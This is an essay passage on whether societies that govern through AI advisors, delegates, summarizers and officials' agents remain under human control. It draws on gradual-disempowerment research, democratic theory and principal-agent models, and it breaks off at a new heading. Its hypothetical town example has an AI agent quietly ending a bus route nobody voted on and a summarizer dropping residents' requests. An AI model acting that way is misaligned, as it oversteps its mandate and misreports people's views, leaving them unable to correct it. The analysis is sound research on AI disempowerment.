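# Does steering society through AI advisors and delegates still count as human control?

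## What is a control-based definition, and what do AI intermediaries do?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as people intend. Researchers usually ask whether a single system does what its users or makers want. Some now ask whether the economy, state and culture of a society that relies heavily on AI still follow what its people want. Several of them use a control-based definition, under which a society shaped by AI is misaligned when people can no longer steer it, whatever the outcomes. Steering here means changing collective decisions so that they follow what people want.

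Definitions of disempowerment vary widely. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, applies the term whenever humans, or values that humans endorse, lose causal influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future course of the systems they live in. One of its examples is humanity losing its ability to steer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a more extreme condition, permanent disempowerment, in which humanity has lost both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term path and every realistic means of regaining it. A town that follows a bad algorithm for a year and then drops it has been disempowered in the essay's sense, but its situation falls far short of permanent disempowerment.

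Neither wording requires that people end up poor or unhappy. Sienicki and Sienicki say that the loss may come with continued survival and material prosperity. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in an expertly managed society. One reason to call such a society misaligned anyway is prudential. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares keeping effective human control with accepting a future that people do not control and trying to arrange for it to be good anyway. He thinks the second option is possible but very hard, and the odds especially bad if people lose control without meaning to. Control is then a form of insurance, because people who can still steer can notice that things have gone badly and change course.

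### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for judging societies this way. They hypothesize that people lose influence gradually as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. Some of the pressure is explicit, because people vote and choose what to buy. The rest is implicit and comes from the need of firms, governments and cultures for human labour and thought. For example, a government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools even if no voter asks for them. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because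 they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective recipe for growth.

When AI does the work instead, the implicit pressure weakens because the institution runs without people. Competition speeds this up, since a firm or ministry that keeps humans in important jobs starts to look slow and eventually irresponsible. Duvenaud compares keeping them there to letting a child perform surgery on a "take your kid to work" day. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less to gain from educating them or sharing power with them, and a state that keeps doing so may fall behind its rivals. Losing influence in one area also worsens the loss in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects both the economy and politics. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an effectively irreversible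 loss of human influence.

Any of these steps could happen even if engineers had fully solved single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably does what one principal (the person or group it acts for) wants. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, its producers know what it is, and those who make something better lose their audience. If every producer had a perfectly loyal AI, the market would still reward clickbait, perhaps more efficiently than before. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that alignment does not compose, meaning that individually aligned systems can still form a troublesome collective. These researchers therefore think that inspecting AI systems one by one cannot settle whether a society is aligned.

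The hypothesis is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet observed a society going through the whole sequence. Economists object that there is always more valuable work to do, and that comparative advantage (the principle that even the less productive party gains from trade by doing what it is relatively best at) will keep humans employable at some wage. Duvenaud accepts the principle but replies that employing people at that wage may not be worth the trouble, because they are unreliable compared with the machines around them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, accepted that mass unemployment could take quite a while to arrive, but saw this only as a delay.

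Duvenaud thinks popular control over states is already weak, most obviously in North Korea but to a degree in the West as well. If he is right, governments have been decent mostly because they needed people, and voting did less than citizens suppose. If elections can instead hold a government to its people's wishes even when it does not need them economically, losing that need matters much less. It therefore matters a good deal whether votes, comments and petitions still reflect what people want once AI systems help produce and process them.

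### Why intermediaries trouble the definition

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people and a collective decision. Kulveit and colleagues describe one case, in which formal voting continues while politicians take their advice from AI. Under the control-based definition, it is unclear whether such a country has lost control, and the two simple ways of clarifying the definition both fail.

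A definition of human control has to distinguish between kinds of AI mediation. If all mediation counted as lost control, a resident who reads the town's notices through a translation program would have lost control, even though the program helps her follow the debate and so adds to her influence. But it isn't enough to require only that people keep the last word. They would then count as in control of a society where machines pick the questions, supply the arguments and draft the laws, even if they approved whatever they were given and steered nothing.

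Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this gap, listing among their open problems how to tell beneficial augmentation of human abilities from harmful displacement of human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a paper on AI in the armed forces, repeats this as a research priority and adds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, acting for people who could not otherwise keep up, as one remedy, so their paper presents the same kind of system as both a possible cause of the problem and a possible remedy. The later dispute over personal AI representatives starts from this difficulty.

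In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that people who write about losing control seldom say what control is. People are in control, by their definition, when they can choose goals that are within reach but "not a foregone conclusion", and can then reliably achieve them. They distinguish an entity, which sets goals, from a system, which the entity uses to reach them. They note that a farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry, so power over things is not quite what people want. On this account, people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. Control also comes in levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a town could let a machine set the bus timetable and still decide whether to have buses.

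This handles the two extreme cases fairly well. The translation program is part of the system the resident uses to pursue her goals. The people who approve whatever arrives have stopped setting goals, and the result of their vote is known in advance. The cases in between remain difficult because Chin and colleagues allow entity and system to overlap to any extent. An AI that helps someone work out what she wants is both a means to her goals and a source of them.

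Sienicki and Sienicki look at the arrangement around the AI and argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the whole arrangement. Whether these rights are effective matters a lot, because a right to replace a system is of little use to people who can no longer tell whether it serves them.

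Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed account for individual users in *Who's in Charge?*. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI assistant might lead her to think that the forest is scrubland. It might leave her facts intact but press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or she might keep both her facts and her values but, short of time, ask the assistant to draft a public comment and send in a text that misstates her position. On this account, neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. For example, someone is not disempowered just because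 she gives up navigating by the stars once she has satellite navigation.

They also connect the individual user to society, arguing that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If the work of those teams drifts away from human values and still wins because it is faster or better, important parts of the economy and culture will drift with it. But a definition built for one person in one conversation does not cover how a thousand such conversations add up to a collective decision. Understanding that requires looking at the points where AI can enter the decision.

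### Four roles in one decision

Roughly, people reach a collective decision by forming views, expressing them, combining them and carrying out the result. Each step has its own kind of AI intermediary.

An advisor is an AI system that informs or recommends while a person makes the choice. It plays a role when people are forming a view. A chatbot that explains a ballot question is an advisor. An algorithm that selects the news someone reads is also an advisor, in a looser sense. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lists news selection among the ways AI already shapes political life.

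A delegate expresses a person's views for them by speaking, bargaining or voting in their name. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a working platform for such delegates. Each user's agent interviews the user to learn their views, then takes part in deliberations when the user is absent. The user can inspect and correct what the agent produces. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which studies "digital twins" of citizens, states that any such agent must first represent the citizen's preferences accurately enough. The general term for this accuracy is fidelity, the degree to which an intermediary's output matches what its principal wants or would have done.

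A summarizer does all or much of the work of condensing many people's views into a text that others act on. *Agora* (2026) describes experiments by Tessler and colleagues in which an AI system wrote consensus statements for groups, and participants often preferred them to statements by human mediators.

The official's agent works at the last step, preparing or carrying out decisions for a public official, for instance by drafting an order or allocating a budget. Pournaras and colleagues report that AI increasingly informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies.

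The borders between these roles are not always sharp. In the forest example, the resident who asks for a draft comment is using the software as an advisor if she reads the draft, changes it and decides to send it, but as a delegate if she sends it unread.

To compare the roles, suppose a town of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to make its buses free. The council invites written comments, settles the wording of a ballot question, and holds a vote in which everyone takes part. A transport officer then turns the result into a scheme. Without any AI, 520 residents would vote for free buses and 480 against. If 21 of the 520 change sides, the proposal fails by 499 to 501.

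An AI advisor comes in before the voter decides. A woman who takes the bus twice a month asks a chatbot whether free fares would reduce traffic. It gives her an estimate and may or may not mention the cost. She makes up her own mind and casts her own vote. But if the chatbot leaves out the cost when several hundred of her neighbours ask the same question, they all miss the same information, in a town where the margin is only 21 people.

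A nurse who works nights has no time for any of this and leaves it to an AI delegate. She favours free buses, but only if the late service continues. The delegate sends the council a comment in favour and, if the town's rules allow it, votes yes. Her opinion has not changed, but the delegate may have left out her condition about the late service.

Meanwhile 300 residents have sent in comments, and the council uses a summarizer to condense them into a single page. Forty of the comments, most from one estate at the edge of town, ask for later buses and don't mention fares. The page describes wide support for better access to public transport. The councillors read only the page and put free fares on the ballot, so the voters never get to choose between cheaper buses and later ones.

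The town votes yes, but the vote doesn't settle details such as whether visitors pay, whether the offer covers rush hour, or where the money comes from. The transport officer asks an AI agent to prepare the order, and it proposes free travel outside peak hours, paid for by ending the Sunday route. The officer signs the order. Nobody in the town voted to end the Sunday route, although the officer could have refused to sign.

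Throughout all of this, the town has counted every vote correctly. Newspapers, campaigners, councillors and clerks have long done the same four jobs that AI does here, and theorists of popular control were debating whether people govern themselves through such intermediaries well before any of them were machines.

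## Does governing through human representatives count as control?

No country of millions decides everything by popular vote. The political philosopher Philip Pettit assumes in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) that government by plebiscite is not feasible and would ruin public deliberation, so democratic government must be representative. If control meant deciding everything oneself, no large society would ever have had it, and AI could not take it away. The control-based definition therefore needs an account of control that people can exercise through ministers, experts and elected members, and can also lose.

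### From influence to control

Pettit's 2008 article "Three Conceptions of Democratic Control" compares three accounts of what it takes for people to control their government. On one account, they control it whenever what they want has a causal effect on what it does. This condition is too weak, because a government that polled its citizens every month and then did the opposite of what they wanted would meet it. Its policy would still change whenever opinion did.

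A more demanding account requires the people to form a common will, which the government then carries out. A chess club can do this, but people in a large state disagree about too much. Pettit (2019) gives two reasons in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* why counting votes does not produce a common will either. Outvoted citizens have no reason to regard the majority's will as their own, and a majority can contradict itself. Suppose three councillors vote on whether their town needs later buses, whether it can afford them, and whether both are true. Ann and Ben vote yes on the first question, Ann and Carl on the second, and only Ann on the third. The majority view is then that the town needs later buses and that it can afford them, but that these are not both true.

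Pettit prefers an institutional account, in which elections, courts, a free press, auditors and protest together push the government in a direction people can accept, without anyone having to plan on behalf of everybody. He uses traffic to illustrate the difference between influence and control. A man who wanders into a crossing and waves his arms changes what the drivers do, but he can't direct them unless they recognise his signals, as they would a police officer's. IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, applies this distinction to politics in a discussion of Pettit's work, arguing that politicians may react to voters without steering towards anything the voters want.

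In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argues that popular influence counts as control only if it is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, and pushes the state in a direction acceptable at least to people who are prepared to live on equal terms with others. Influence is individualized when each person has a share in it. Pettit would secure this by letting individuals contest decisions, since voting alone gives little influence to a group that loses every vote. Influence is unconditioned when it does not depend on the government's goodwill, and Pettit relies on citizens' readiness to resist to keep it that way. To make influence efficacious, he would shield its channels from private lobbies and the distorting effects of electoral pressure.

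A person can have this kind of control and still be overruled. Suppose a man who spends too much on weekend trips gives a friend his passport and tells her to return it only at a week's notice. If he begs for it on a Friday and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on terms he set himself. A citizen can't set the state's terms alone, because the state has power over everyone else too. Pettit therefore asks for terms that everyone is ready to accept and that come from a system of influence to which everyone has equal access. His test is whether people who lose out, say because a zoning decision lowers the value of their houses, have reason to see the decision as tough luck, like a natural accident.

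Pettit then imagines a committee that governs only on grounds that everyone accepts as relevant. It can defend its options, voting procedure and final choices to everybody, so nobody has a complaint about what it decides. He still thinks it dominates the citizens, because nothing forces it to govern this way. This matters for AI intermediaries because people often defend them by pointing to the quality of their output. A summarizer may have been fair to every resident so far, but it is in the committee's position if the residents could do nothing about unfair summaries.

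The political scientist Sean Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, objects that Pettit's model of democracy falls short of his theory. The theory calls for a direction that everyone is disposed to accept, but the model only stops the government from breaking norms that everyone shares. A policy can respect every shared norm and still be unacceptable to each citizen because it breaks some norm that she holds but not everyone shares.

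Ingham also shows that such a government can respond to people in the wrong direction. His example uses principles of justice, but bus fares can show the same structure. The council can make buses free everywhere, charge full fares everywhere, or make buses free in the centre only. Ruth and Omar both hold that the budget must balance, which it does under all three schemes, and that every district must get the same terms, which rules out the centre-only scheme. Omar also holds that riders should pay. The council likes the centre-only scheme best and full fares least, so of the two schemes that meet the shared norms, it chooses free buses everywhere, which Omar finds unacceptable.

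Then Omar changes his mind. He no longer insists that riders pay or that everyone gets equal terms, and now holds that people on the poor estate at the edge of town must ride free. The council's current policy, free buses everywhere, becomes the only scheme he can accept. But his change of mind leaves the balanced budget as the only norm he and Ruth share, so the council may now switch to the centre-only scheme, and it does.

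One could try to forbid this by requiring that policy move from one option to another only if somebody has gained a reason to prefer the new option or lost a reason to prefer the old one. Ingham proves that with at least three options, a government can meet this requirement and obey all shared norms only if one citizen is a dictator, in the sense that policy must always satisfy every norm she accepts. He derives this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voting rules that people can manipulate by voting insincerely. He does not conclude that Pettit is wrong about control, because he finds the extra requirement less compelling than equality or obedience to shared norms. He adds that richer information about people, such as the strength of their preferences, can sometimes provide a way around such results. An occasional perverse response therefore does not prove that an intermediary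 has taken control away, because institutions run entirely by people would produce some too.

### Controlling what one has no view about

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought all such accounts give the public too much credit. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that the people in a democracy do not rule but only accept or refuse the men who will rule them. He claimed that on most issues the typical citizen has no definite opinion and puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Where people do have opinions, he argued, politicians and interest groups have manufactured them, much as advertisers create demand, so the will of the people is "the product and not the motive power of the ...".

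In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham (2016) grants this picture of citizens for the sake of argument but denies that Schumpeter's conclusion follows. The argument from ignorance needs the premise that people control an issue only if they have a will about it, and Schumpeter never defends that premise. Ingham tests it on an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank whenever he likes. Monetary policy bores the autocrat, and he has no idea what interest rates should be. But whatever rate he came to want, he would tell the banker, and the banker would set it to keep his job. The autocrat therefore controls monetary policy even before he forms an opinion about it. Ingham borrows Pettit's comparison to a rider who lets the horse wander but could turn it at any moment.

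As with the autocrat, the people control policy in some area if the government would enact whatever policy they collectively wanted. Elections are one thing that might make this true, since politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to behave as the banker does. This property is called counterfactual responsiveness, meaning that the decision would have been different if the principals had wanted something different. Ingham argues that it is valuable because principals who are indifferent now may not stay indifferent. When a conservative billionaire buys a newspaper and leaves the editors alone, people still worry about his control of it because he might take an interest later.

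Ingham adds that only something capable of having a will can have control, so an autocrat in a coma has none. Without this restriction, a river would count as controlling a valley simply because the valley would obey if the river had wishes. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with majorities preferring free buses to late-night buses, late-night buses to a new road, and the new road to free buses. It is then unclear what the collective will is. Ingham sets this problem aside, assuming that a suitable amendment can deal with it without undermining his reply to Schumpeter.

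This part of the argument succeeds against Schumpeter. People who express no opinion on a decision have not necessarily lost control of it, and if control required an opinion on every bus route, no society would have it. But the banker example assumes, without saying so, that the autocrat can find out what rate the banker has set, tell him to change it, and sack him if he refuses. In the town described in the last section, nobody had a view about the Sunday route when the officer signed the order ending it. The residents controlled the route only if an objection would have saved it, and to object in time, they had to hear about the order first.

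Ingham also needs to develop his restriction further. He passes over it quickly because even Schumpeter did not think ordinary citizens incapable of forming a will. A person who has never thought about bus finance can read up on it over a weekend. But a town that has left its transport planning to others for thirty years, and has nobody left who can read the accounts, has moved some way from the indifferent autocrat towards the comatose one. Ingham's definition has no category between the two, although gradual disempowerment would put whole societies there.

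### Who makes the public want what it wants?

To address the argument from manipulation, Ingham gives the autocrat an adviser who can convince him of anything about a policy's effect on unemployment. The autocrat still controls whether the policy goes ahead, because it goes ahead if and only if he wants it. The adviser deceives him because he is the one who decides. But the autocrat loses control over unemployment. Ingham compares him to an investor who knows nothing about finance and has a self-serving adviser. The investor decides where his money goes, but he no longer controls when he can retire. By the same reasoning, if voters never hear how much free buses cost, they still control the fares but may not control the town's budget.

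Ingham then imagines a stronger adviser, who could make the autocrat want whatever policy the adviser wanted. Policy still follows the autocrat's will, but his will now follows the adviser's, so the adviser controls policy through him. Aristotle described democracies of this kind, in which the people had power over everything and demagogues had power over the people's opinions. Ingham accepts that this is not popular rule. For the people to rule, they must control policy, and nobody else may have dominating control over public opinion, meaning the power to determine what the public wants rather than just influence it.

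Political scientists have good evidence that parties influence their supporters' views. In a US survey experiment, John Bullock gave people a fictitious report that the Republican Party supported expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Republicans who read it became more likely to support the expansion. Ingham explains such results by suggesting that voters who know little about a bill take their party's support as a sign that it fits their own outlook. They do this only while they believe that the party's outlook explains its position, so a conservative party that backed an enormous welfare programme would mostly damage its credibility. A party can mislead its supporters occasionally or slightly, but it can't make them want just anything.

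Even if every party dominated its own supporters, competition between parties might keep them from dominating the public as a whole. To do that, they would have to agree with each other, and then a competitor could win votes by opposing them. Ingham compares this to a competitive market, where producers as a group cannot set the price.

Ingham's definition of domination is the right one for a control-based definition. The political scientist John Zaller had proposed instead that elites dominate opinion when they lead citizens to views they would not hold if they knew the best available information and analysis. Ingham objects that an elite with unlimited power over opinion would then not be dominating anyone as long as it used that power to keep people well informed. Zaller's definition could be enough for someone interested only in whether citizens end up with sound views, but not for someone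 asking whether people are still steering, because it makes the answer depend on how the elite chooses to behave.

The reassurance about competition is less secure. Ingham presents it as a plausible conjecture, and it requires rivals who want different things and reach the same people. A market for advice may or may not meet these conditions. If most of a town asks the same AI advisor, for example, no rival advisor offsets its influence. How much AI advisors can move opinion is an empirical question.

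Ingham's definition also leaves a gap when nobody is in charge. Dominating control requires a person or group whose wishes the public ends up following. Kulveit and colleagues describe a culture drifting under competitive pressure in a direction that nobody chose. By Ingham's definition, the people of that society could still rule, because no one else controls what they want. He was replying to Schumpeter, who worried about elites, so he had no reason to cover this case. Anyone who uses his definition to judge a society full of AI intermediaries needs to cover it.

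In *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter*, Pettit agrees with Schumpeter that people's preferences are too messy and too easy to manipulate for a common will to guide the state. He looks for control instead in constitutional limits and in people's power to contest what the government does. Under Ingham's account, a town can be self-governing even if one estate loses every vote, as long as policy follows the majority. Pettit's account rules this out because the people on the estate would have no effective share in influence over policy.

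### How much may a representative decide?

When people do have a view, it is unsettled how closely a representative must follow it. Hanna Pitkin discussed this old dispute in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A delegate, in her sense, follows the instructions of the people he represents, while a trustee uses his own judgment about what is good for them. An AI delegate could be built to do either. The nurse from the last section wants free buses as long as the late service continues. Suppose she tells her representative to vote for free buses, and then it turns out that the money will come from the late service. A strict delegate would still vote yes. A trustee would vote no, which may be closer to what she wants, but he might also vote no because he thinks night work is bad for her.

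Pitkin held that each side is partly right, since someone who only relays orders is a tool and someone who ignores people's wishes is treating them as wards. She concluded that representing people means acting in their interest while being responsive to them. A representative may go against their wishes, but must then explain why to them in terms of their interests, and cannot be at odds with them all the time. This standard is looser than following stated instructions and harder to check, because it depends on whether the explanation is good.

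According to *democracy setup and control* (2007), a blog post on a philosophy seminar, Pettit distinguishes representatives by what makes them reliable. Elected politicians are deputies, who respond to the public because it can reward or punish them. Members of a citizens' jury, chosen by lot, are proxies. Nobody can vote them out, but they indicate what the public would want because they are a sample of it. Pettit counts both as forms of popular control. Deputies go wrong when the public stops watching, and proxies go wrong when the sample does not resemble the people it stands for. A citizen's digital twin is closer to a proxy, so threatening to replace it does little good unless somebody can tell whether it resembles her.

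In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano argues for a division of labour in which citizens choose their society's aims, including how to trade them off against each other, and politicians, officials and experts choose the means. Most citizens lack the time and training to compare bus contracts, but they can say whether cheap travel matters more to them than frequent travel. Citizens stay in charge as long as the people who choose the means actually pursue the citizens' aims.

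Choosing a means often involves choosing between aims. The transport officer's order was a means of providing free buses, but paying for them by ending the Sunday route put cheap weekday travel ahead of any travel on Sundays. No rule can identify all such choices in advance. In later work, Christiano looks for people who can spot them. Politicians and journalists often understand part of what experts know, and experts with different political sympathies can check one another.

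Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, gives experts a similar place. He wants independent officials to look after elections, interest rates, statistics and prosecutions, with a brief and checks set by transparent procedures. He would not have the public elect them, because that could give them motives that conflict with their job. His central banker is therefore harder to remove than Ingham's. The two accounts are compatible if the public controls the bank's brief. The public would not set the interest rate, but the bank would have a different mandate if the public wanted one. Pettit also allows control to be on standby. Citizens who are ready to protest exercise some control even when they don't protest, as do the inspectorates and campaign groups that keep watch for them.

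### Weber's warning

Max Weber doubted that a right to dismiss officials gives anyone much control over them. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, he wrote that the political master faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. He thought this held whether the master was a monarch, a parliament, or a people that could hold referendums and remove officials. Bureaucracies add to their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret.

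On Weber's account, Ingham's banker does not need to disobey. He can report that the rate the autocrat wants would bring down the currency, and the autocrat, who has no other source of information, will withdraw the request. The autocrat keeps what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, but the banker now has real authority, effective control over what is decided. Weber was generalizing from history, and he overstated the case, since ministers do overrule their officials. But he recognized that a power of dismissal depends on having knowledge the official has not selected. In his wartime writings on the German parliament, he proposed giving parliamentary committees the right to question officials and see their files, so that the officials' master would have such knowledge.

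### Conditions on any intermediary

These theories place few requirements on what an intermediary is made of, so their conditions apply to software as well as to clerks. The intermediary's actions must change when its principals' wishes change, normally in the direction they want, even on matters where they are currently silent. Not every detail has to respond in this way, provided that the principals could change the instructions the intermediary follows in settling the details.

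Something other than a good record has to make the intermediary responsive. Ingham's banker obeys because he wants to keep his job. An AI system has no job to lose, so its responsiveness has to come from how its makers built it and from who can correct, replace or overrule it. If only the company that runs a town's summarizer can do these things, the system may be highly responsive to the company rather than to the town. The principals also need a way to learn what the intermediary did without relying on its own account.

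The principals must still be able to form their own views, and no single party may be in a position to determine those views. Rival sources of advice help with this only if they are independent of each other. Intermediaries must refer choices between aims back to the principals, including choices that arise within a technical proposal. An intermediary that departs from the principals' stated wishes must give them reasons they can examine.

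Pettit would add that each person needs some way to object individually. The forty residents who asked for later buses would have needed to see the summarizer's page before the councillors settled the ballot question. Ingham's definition does not require this, since it concerns only the people as a whole. Pettit concedes that existing states only partly meet his conditions, which he calls an ideal to regulate by. It would therefore be unfair to fail an AI intermediary for missing a standard that the newspaper, clerk or councillor before it also missed. It is fairer to compare how well each of them met it.

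## Can a better outcome come with less control?

People often hand over a decision because they expect somebody else to make it better, and they are often right. Economists have modelled this exchange for decades, mostly with firms in mind. In their models, a principal, such as an owner or manager, depends on an agent who knows more than she does and wants something slightly different. Economists can work out separately how well the principal does and who determines the decision, and more control often doesn't bring her a better outcome.

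### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turns Weber's point about officials' knowledge into a model of how an agent can gain real authority while the principal keeps the formal right to decide. The agent searches for a project to propose, and the principal can investigate too. If she learns which project suits her best, she chooses it whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent learns anything, she approves his favourite, because it will probably serve her fairly well and a blind choice could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she could have refused.

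Let E be the probability that the principal becomes informed and e the probability that the agent does. Her best project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a fraction. Before deducting her own effort, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. Raising E increases this directly but lowers e, because an agent who expects her to overrule him has less reason to search.

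Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 1 and α is 0.8. A busy council informs itself on 20% of its transport decisions, and its officer informs himself on 90%. The council's expected benefit is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.776, and the officer's choice prevails 72% of the time. If the council triples its attention to 60% and the discouraged officer halves his effort, the officer's choice prevails only 18% of the time. The council now makes most of the decisions itself, but its expected benefit falls to 0.744, even before counting its extra hours of work.

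Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run organization always overloads the principal somewhat, because a principal with too much to read can credibly promise not to interfere. Urgent decisions also shift real authority to the agent, since the principal has time only for a cursory check. Having many principals can do the same when each hopes that another will do the checking. A resident who would get a thousandth of the benefit from a better bus order has little reason to spend her evening reading the order. But having many principals can instead help them keep real authority if checking quickly exhausts any one person, because they can share the work.

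*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies the distinction to software, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. But Aghion and Tirole's main reason for tolerating this applies less well to AI, because overruling software does not discourage it. A council that checks its AI agent more closely spends more staff time and waits longer for decisions, but it need not lose the agent's effort.

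### The last bus

An example that economists have used since the 1970s shows the tradeoff between advice and delegation. Suppose the town has to set the departure time of its last bus. The best time depends on when people travel. It is equally likely to be any moment between 11:00 pm and midnight, and only the transport officer knows it. Let x be the best time and a the chosen time, on a scale where 11:00 pm is 0 and midnight is 1. The council's loss is the squared distance between them, (a − x)², so big mistakes count for much more than small ones. The officer sympathizes with people who work late, so his ideal time is always x + 0.1, six minutes later than the council's.

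If the council decides alone, it does best to choose the middle of the hour, 11:30. Its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The council could instead ask the officer for advice and then decide. But if the council believed him, he would not report the truth. When the best time was 11:20, he would say 11:26. A council that knew this would subtract six minutes, he would then add more, and the council would soon learn nothing from his exact figures. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium an expert in this position in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

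Here the officer can credibly say only "early" or "late". Let c be the dividing point. The council picks the middle of the lower interval, c/2, after "early" and the middle of the upper interval, (1 + c)/2, after "late". If the truth is exactly c, the officer must find both choices equally good, or he would misreport when the truth is near c. His ideal time, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two choices, which gives c = 0.3, or 11:18. The council sets the bus for 11:09 after "early" and 11:39 after "late". When the truth is 11:18, the officer wants 11:24, which is fifteen minutes from either bus time.

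A third message would not be credible. Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* that each interval must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three intervals would need a scale longer than 1.2. With two, the council's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The advice removes well over half of the loss, and the council still sets the time itself.

Finally, the council could let the officer set the time. He would choose x + 0.1, so the bus would always leave six minutes later than the council would like, and the loss would be 0.1², or 0.010. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) shows that in this model delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys any information. Delegation adds a small error but uses everything the officer knows, most of which is lost when he only advises.

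Once the bias reaches 0.25, the officer can no longer say anything credible, but letting him decide is still better than choosing 11:30 blindly. When the bias passes about 0.29, or 17 minutes, its square exceeds 1/12 and the council does better deciding alone. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proves more generally that a principal should delegate rather than ask for advice as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

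Delegating helps only if the council does not override the officer. When he announces 11:42, the council can work out that 11:36 would suit it better. If it makes that correction, he will expect more and exaggerate, and his reports will again be reduced to "early" and "late". The council keeps its loss to 0.010 only by promising not to use what it learns. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A modest limit can help, though. Ottaviani calculates that the best one here would forbid any time after 11:54, which reduces the loss to about 0.009, but the council has to know the officer's bias to set it.

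Groups can also benefit from limiting their own freedom to change course. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on collective behaviour, discusses games in which players must reach a target together and can let autonomous agents play for them. The review suggests that delegation works as a commitment that keeps players from changing course in response to others. Even players who could revise their agents' strategies appeared to react less to a bad first round than people playing for themselves. Being slower to change course helped these groups, but only because they still wanted to reach the target.

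### When the council changes its mind

Suppose the council now decides that the late bus costs too much and should leave twelve minutes earlier than before, whatever the travel data show. The council's ideal falls from x to x − 0.2, but nobody tells the officer, who goes on choosing x + 0.1. Every night the bus now leaves eighteen minutes later than the council wants, and the loss is 0.3², or 0.090. That is worse than the loss from deciding alone, which is still 0.083 because the council can move its guess from 11:30 to 11:18.

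The change does less harm when the officer only advises. He still says "early" or "late", and the council subtracts twelve minutes from whatever it would have chosen, so its loss stays at 0.031. If he hears about the change, the gap between their ideals becomes 0.3, which is too wide for credible advice, and the council's loss rises to 0.083, the same as with no adviser. In this model, a council that makes its own decisions never does worse with an adviser than without one.

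| How the council decides | Expected loss at first | After its ideal moves 12 minutes earlier, officer unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| After hearing advice | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| By delegating | 0.010 | 0.090 |

Before the council changed its mind, delegation had the best results of the three arrangements, but it was also the only one in which the bus time did not depend on what the council wanted. The officer's aim happened to be close to the council's. A second officer who always found out what the council wanted and added six minutes would have produced the same timetables for years, with the same loss of 0.010. After the council changed its mind, the second officer's loss would have stayed the same, while the first officer's rose to 0.090. Only the second officer is counterfactually responsive, and the town could not have told from the earlier record which one it had.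 Good results under delegation are therefore not evidence that the principal is still in control.

Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires that people can reliably achieve their goals and that they can choose them. By the first requirement, a council that delegates and gets closer to its goal could be said to have gained control, as long as the goal stays the same. But if the council decides it wants an earlier bus, it won't get one under the first officer unless it changes his instructions or takes the decision back. If it can do either at next month's meeting, it keeps control of the timetable over the year, even though it gave up control of each night's bus. If it has signed a ten-year contract, or no longer has anyone who could draw up a timetable, it loses control over the year as well.

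The example also shows why people would willingly give up control without making a mistake. At the outset, a council that insists on deciding after advice does 0.021 worse than one that delegates. It accepts this loss to be able to change its mind, and the loss looks like waste until the council changes its mind.

### Representatives that have to be told

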